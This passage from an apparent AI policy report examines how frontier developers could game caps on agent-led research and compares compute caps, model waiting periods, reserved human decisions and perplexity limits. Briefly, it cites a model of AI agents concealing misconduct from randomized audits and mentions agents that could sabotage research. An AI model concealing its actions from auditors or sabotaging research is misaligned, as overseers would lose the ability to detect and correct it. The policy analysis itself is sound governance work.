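Audits raise the chance of catching a firm that games the cap. Lawmakers could also reduce what the firm gains by gaming, either by adding conditions to the share cap or by limiting something else. Each of these designs makes some kinds of gaming harder but leaves others open:

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|
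| A limit on each line of research | Concentrating AI-led work in closed loops | Merging lines, or padding them with trivial human tasks |
| Several measures, all of which must be under the cap | Splitting and bundling tasks | Keeping work out of every record |
| A broad clause against avoidance | Lawful tricks that nobody foresaw | Inventing business reasons for a trick |
| A cap on computing power for research | Splitting tasks and staging human decisions | Relabelling research, or using another company's chips |
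| A waiting period for new models | Splitting tasks and staging human decisions | Describing a model as minor or unfinished |
| Decisions reserved for people | Hiding important decisions in a low average share | Rubber stamps, and dividing one decision into several |
| A limit on how well models predict text | Changing only the records of research | Making a model look worse at prediction |

### Limits on each line of research

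A company-wide cap of 20% lets a firm use its whole allowance on closed loops. Suppose again that the firm has ten lines of research with ten equal tasks each, but that the law also caps each line at 40%. The firm then has to spread its 20 AI-led tasks over at least five lines. If a task takes a person one day and agents are ten times as fast, the fastest line takes 6.4 days, compared with one day for a closed loop.

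The firm would then have a reason to redraw the boundaries between projects. To bring the autonomous share of a closed loop of ten tasks down to 40%, it would have to combine the loop with 15 assisted tasks (10 / 25), which it could take from another project or invent. An auditor could ask what the combined project was supposed to produce. But real projects often share code, data and staff, so many mergers would look reasonable.

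The law could instead name steps that people must closely direct in every line of research, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. A firm would then gain nothing by inventing 15 trivial tasks. It could still stage a human decision at each named step, but auditors would know which decisions to examine.

### Several measures that must agree

Pistillo and colleagues think no single measure can reliably show how much research a company has handed to agents. A law could require the autonomous share to be calculated in three ways, for example by the number of tasks, the days a skilled researcher would need for them, and the computing power used. The company would have to stay under the cap on all three.

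Suppose a firm's autonomous share is 30% on all three measures. If it splits every assisted task in two, its share by number of tasks falls to 17.6%, but the other two stay at 30%, so it is still over the cap. Averaging the three would work less well, because splitting the tasks would lower the average to 25.9%.

Applying the cap to three measures would make honest firms more likely to breach it by mistake. If a firm just under the cap has a 5% chance of mistakenly exceeding it on each measure, and the errors are independent, it has a 14% chance of exceeding it on at least one (1 − 0.95³). The measures can also differ without any gaming, since experiments on small models use little computing power. A regulator could therefore treat a breach on one measure as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

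Combining measures helps only if they come from different records. If all three depend on the firm's task log, a project left out of the log is left out of every measure. Payroll records, chip logs and the codebase are harder to falsify together, because different people keep them and a false entry in one may conflict with the others.

### Penalties that grow with the gain

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, restate the standard economic result, from Gary Becker's work of 1968, that people are deterred from misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. So the fine has to satisfy:

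fine > gain / chance of getting caught

If gaming is worth $100 million to a firm and the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter it. The fine must also rise as agents improve.

A regulator will rarely know how much a breach was worth. It could avoid estimating this by deducting the penalty from the firm's future allowance. If it catches one breach in four, it would have to deduct at least four points the next year for each point over the cap. A firm caught three points over would then get a cap of 8% the next year instead of 20%. Since both the gain and the penalty consist of AI-led research, the penalty would grow as agents became more useful.

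But a firm five points over would lose its whole allowance, so exceeding the cap by more would bring no further penalty. Fines would have to cover larger breaches. A developer that expected an early lead to become permanent might not care about next year's allowance, or might plan to game that year's cap too.

Gans and Holden model misbehaving AI agents rather than companies, but some of their results seem relevant here. In the model, stronger auditing leads the remaining violators to hide their violations better. Rare audits can still deter misconduct if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and nobody can learn in advance what the auditors will check. The penalty for deleting logs should therefore be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst breach the logs could have shown. If the fine were $400 million for a breach but only $10 million for missing records, a guilty firm would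 delete its records.

Heavy penalties can only partly replace inspections, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a government may hesitate to bankrupt one of its leading AI developers.

### A clause against avoidance

However carefully lawmakers draft a cap, developers will probably find tricks that nobody foresaw. To cover these, lawmakers could add a general clause that requires the regulator to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to lower the reported share without lowering real reliance on agents. Many tax laws contain similar clauses.

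Lawyers would call this clause a *standard* and the 20% cap a *rule*. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what is illegal, such as driving faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard might instead ban driving at an excessive speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write but are easier to follow and enforce, so Kaplow's analysis favours them for conduct that happens often in a similar form, and favours standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

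Under a share cap, grading research tasks calls for a rule, because a frontier developer does thousands of them. A standard suits cases where developers create new companies to hold research, since these would be much less common and each would be different.

Suppose the firm bundles its 30 AI-led tasks into 17 and says it did so because agents can now handle bigger jobs. Under the clause, the regulator could ask whether the bundling began just before the reporting period, whether assisted tasks also got bigger, and whether anyone discussed the cap in emails. If the firm had no good answers, the regulator would count 30 tasks.

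The clause would make the law less predictable. A cautious developer might avoid a sensible reorganisation for fear of how it would look. Another could fight in court for years and train several models in the meantime. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by ruling on proposed arrangements in advance. A clause based on purpose would also miss drift, since nobody intends it. A clause based on effects would cover drift, but it would penalise firms that hadn't noticed it.

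Liability law can back up the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that approach, a firm that lawfully gamed the cap might still have to pay for harm its models caused. But the victims would have to trace the harm to the firm's research practices, which could be very difficult.

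### Capping computing power instead

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to *capabilities research* (work that makes models more capable). In their example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI compressing years of AI progress into months) by about a year.

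This cap would apply regardless of who led the research, so a company would gain nothing by splitting tasks, staging human decisions or approving work in batches. But the cap wouldn't keep people involved, because a company could let agents lead all the research that fitted within its 15%.

Companies would classify the workloads in their logs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe around 30 randomly sampled projects that the company didn't count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They would put the disclosures in documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports, which should give chief executives and boards a reason to check the numbers.

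The main difficulty is defining capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but concede that there are many edge cases. The attacks that worry them most include two that need no explicit deception. A company could use somebody else's computing power, or classify capabilities research as something else. For example, it could test a new training method as part of a project on making models more honest. It could also answer customers' questions and then train on the answers, which is why the proposed disclosure shows separately how much of the computing used to serve customers feeds back into training.

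A company could also inflate the total. Because chips differ in speed, the company has to convert them into a common unit for the disclosure. Suppose it has 1,000 new chips and 2,000 old ones, each a quarter as fast as a new one. Its total is 1,500 units, so it may use 225 for capabilities research. If it counts each old chip as half a new one, the total becomes 2,000 and the allowance 300, a third more. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which should make this trick fairly easy to spot.

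Even small errors matter when the cap is low. Dean and Larsen think auditors could achieve an error of 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, but they leave out activities that use very little computing power. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be able to use the rest of their computing power for safety research and customers.

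But broad definitions can discourage useful work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards should reduce strategic gaming without discouraging companies from controlling risks. If a safety project counted towards the cap because it might also improve capabilities, a company would have to give up other research to do it.

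Lifland and colleagues suggest checking whether research is published, which is easier than judging whether it counts as safety research. They would require a company to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for work whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. The company would have little reason to do valuable capabilities research in the published part, because competitors could copy the results. Companies would presumably dispute the exceptions, since some safety research is dangerous to publish.

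*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how a developer should divide its computing power. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing to one before knowing how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety research also advances capabilities. That supports setting a simple share early, but the exception involves the same overlap between safety and capabilities that a company could exploit. Gan also finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. If the model is right, a minimum for safety research might achieve much of what a cap on capabilities research would, but it would be just as vulnerable to relabelling.

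### Making new models wait

A waiting period would limit which models do the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for a US law. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

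Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter period. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

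Suppose a company trains a much better model every 120 days. If it must wait 14 days before using each new model for research, it can use its newest model 88% of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 50%, and a 90-day wait to 25%. Lifland's modelling suggests that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and waiting 14 days by about two weeks. Lifland stresses that these estimated delays are very uncertain. They also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

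A company might well try to avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps. If "significantly greater" meant at least five points on some index of capabilities, a company whose current model scored 100 could train successors that scored 104, 108 and 112. None would have to wait, because each would be only four points better than the last. A better rule would compare each new model with the best one that had already completed its waiting period, so the model that scored 108 would trigger a wait.

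If "advances the frontier" refers to the frontier of the whole industry, a company slightly behind its competitors could greatly improve its own models without ever having to wait.

Companies could also dispute when training finished. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. But because a model can be trained further after its first usable version, a developer could count the waiting period from an early version and keep improving the model in the meantime. It could also use an unfinished model for research and argue that the waiting period hadn't started. A rule could restart the waiting period after any substantial further training and forbid research use of unfinished models, except in the tests that their own training requires. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026)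 offers an alternative that depends less on dates, in which a company could use any model no more capable than the ones it had trained a certain number of months earlier.

The purpose of the research matters too, because a company might have its new model develop better data filters for a safety project and then use the filters everywhere. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists other ways around a waiting period: the company could run the new model on hidden chips, have a version it had already released to the public do the research, or use another company's latest model. An auditor would therefore need to know how the company was using all its computing power, as under a compute cap.

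Like a compute cap, a waiting period wouldn't keep people involved, since older models could lead all the research. But it would give evaluators some time to discover whether a new model was misaligned before it could affect its successor. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but recommends ideally combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

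### Decisions reserved for people

A company could keep its autonomous share low and still let an agent decide to start the most expensive training run of the year. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which consequential decisions they reserve for people. Their examples include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. They propose this disclosure for transparency, but a law could go further and bar agents from making those decisions.

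Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but hasn't said which ones.

A list like this would target the decisions that matter most, and splitting routine tasks wouldn't affect it, but a company could still divide a large decision into smaller ones. If only training runs over $10 million needed human approval, an agent could start five related runs at $9 million each. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion. Limiting that total would help, because the five runs would count as $45 million toward the limit however the company described them.

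Rubber-stamping would be a bigger problem, because a company would need only a few signatures. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring how often people overrule them. Companies would also have to describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. But if a company makes only 20 reserved decisions a year, even five planted proposals would be conspicuous, and five results would be weak evidence of how carefully people judged the real ones.

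### Measuring capability by perplexity

Lawmakers could limit how capable a company's models become, regardless of how it does its research. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits, adjusted over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

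For each word in a text, or piece of a word, the model gives a probability to what actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

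Measuring perplexity would appeal to a regulator because relabelling tasks or moving research to an affiliate wouldn't change the result. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Such training could make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text.

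A company under such a limit would want its model to look bad at prediction. It could flatten the model's probabilities before the test. If the right words got an average probability of 1/5 instead of 1/4, the perplexity would rise from 4 to 5, although the model would still rank the possible words in the same order. An auditor with access to the model could reverse such a simple change. Training the model to predict certain kinds of text badly would be harder to detect.

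Kaplan didn't reject the idea altogether. Anthropic published its own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Lifland and colleagues would use capability measurements, including private tests that companies can't prepare for, as a check on other limits. If models kept improving too quickly under a compute cap, the regulator would tighten the cap, even if it couldn't tell how companies were evading it. This would reduce the benefit of gaming, but honest companies would also face the tighter cap, and every company would have a reason to hide how capable its models were.

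### Whether a precise limit is worth having

Some researchers surveyed by Field, Douglas and Krueger in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubt that a precise threshold can keep tracking the danger. The speed of change gives their view some support. At Anthropic, a 20% cap would have gone from irrelevant to restrictive between February and August 2026. The same share can also become more dangerous if agents gain the ability to sabotage the research. Later agents that lead 10% of it may then be a greater threat than earlier ones that led 20%.

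A law could regulate the danger directly. Lifland and colleagues describe compute shares and limits on model age as imperfect proxies for risk. They think the ideal would be a cap on the risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. In Kaplow's terms, such a cap is closer to a standard than a rule, because companies wouldn't know in advance exactly what was allowed. IFP's thresholds for risky research activities are also based on danger.

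But nobody can measure such risks reliably. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Lifland prefers compute caps, and argues that contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A developer could game a risk assessment by hiring persuasive experts, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse one. It is much easier to check whether a company used more than 15% of its computing power for research, despite the problems of definition.

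Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that governments will eventually try to slow AI development and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one. This is a reason to work out the details early, but not to prefer any particular design.

The case for a crude cap is that gaming costs money, leaves traces and exposes a firm to punishment. Some evidence supports the claim about cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that most of the research spending Chinese firms reported was real, and Palguta and Pertold estimated that Czech officials manipulated only a small minority of contracts. But gaming was cheap enough that California's financially constrained firms reduced their emissions in the state while increasing their total emissions.

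The evidence on traces applies less well to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator would have to rely on logs and witnesses instead of statistics. The argument about punishment is mostly theoretical, because it depends on how often regulators would catch a breach, which nobody has measured for AI research.

The alternatives have even less evidence behind them. The estimated delays from compute caps and waiting periods come from models of AI progress, not trials, and would shrink if companies found ways around the rules. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial, but it began as a voluntary policy with no legal penalty for breaking it.
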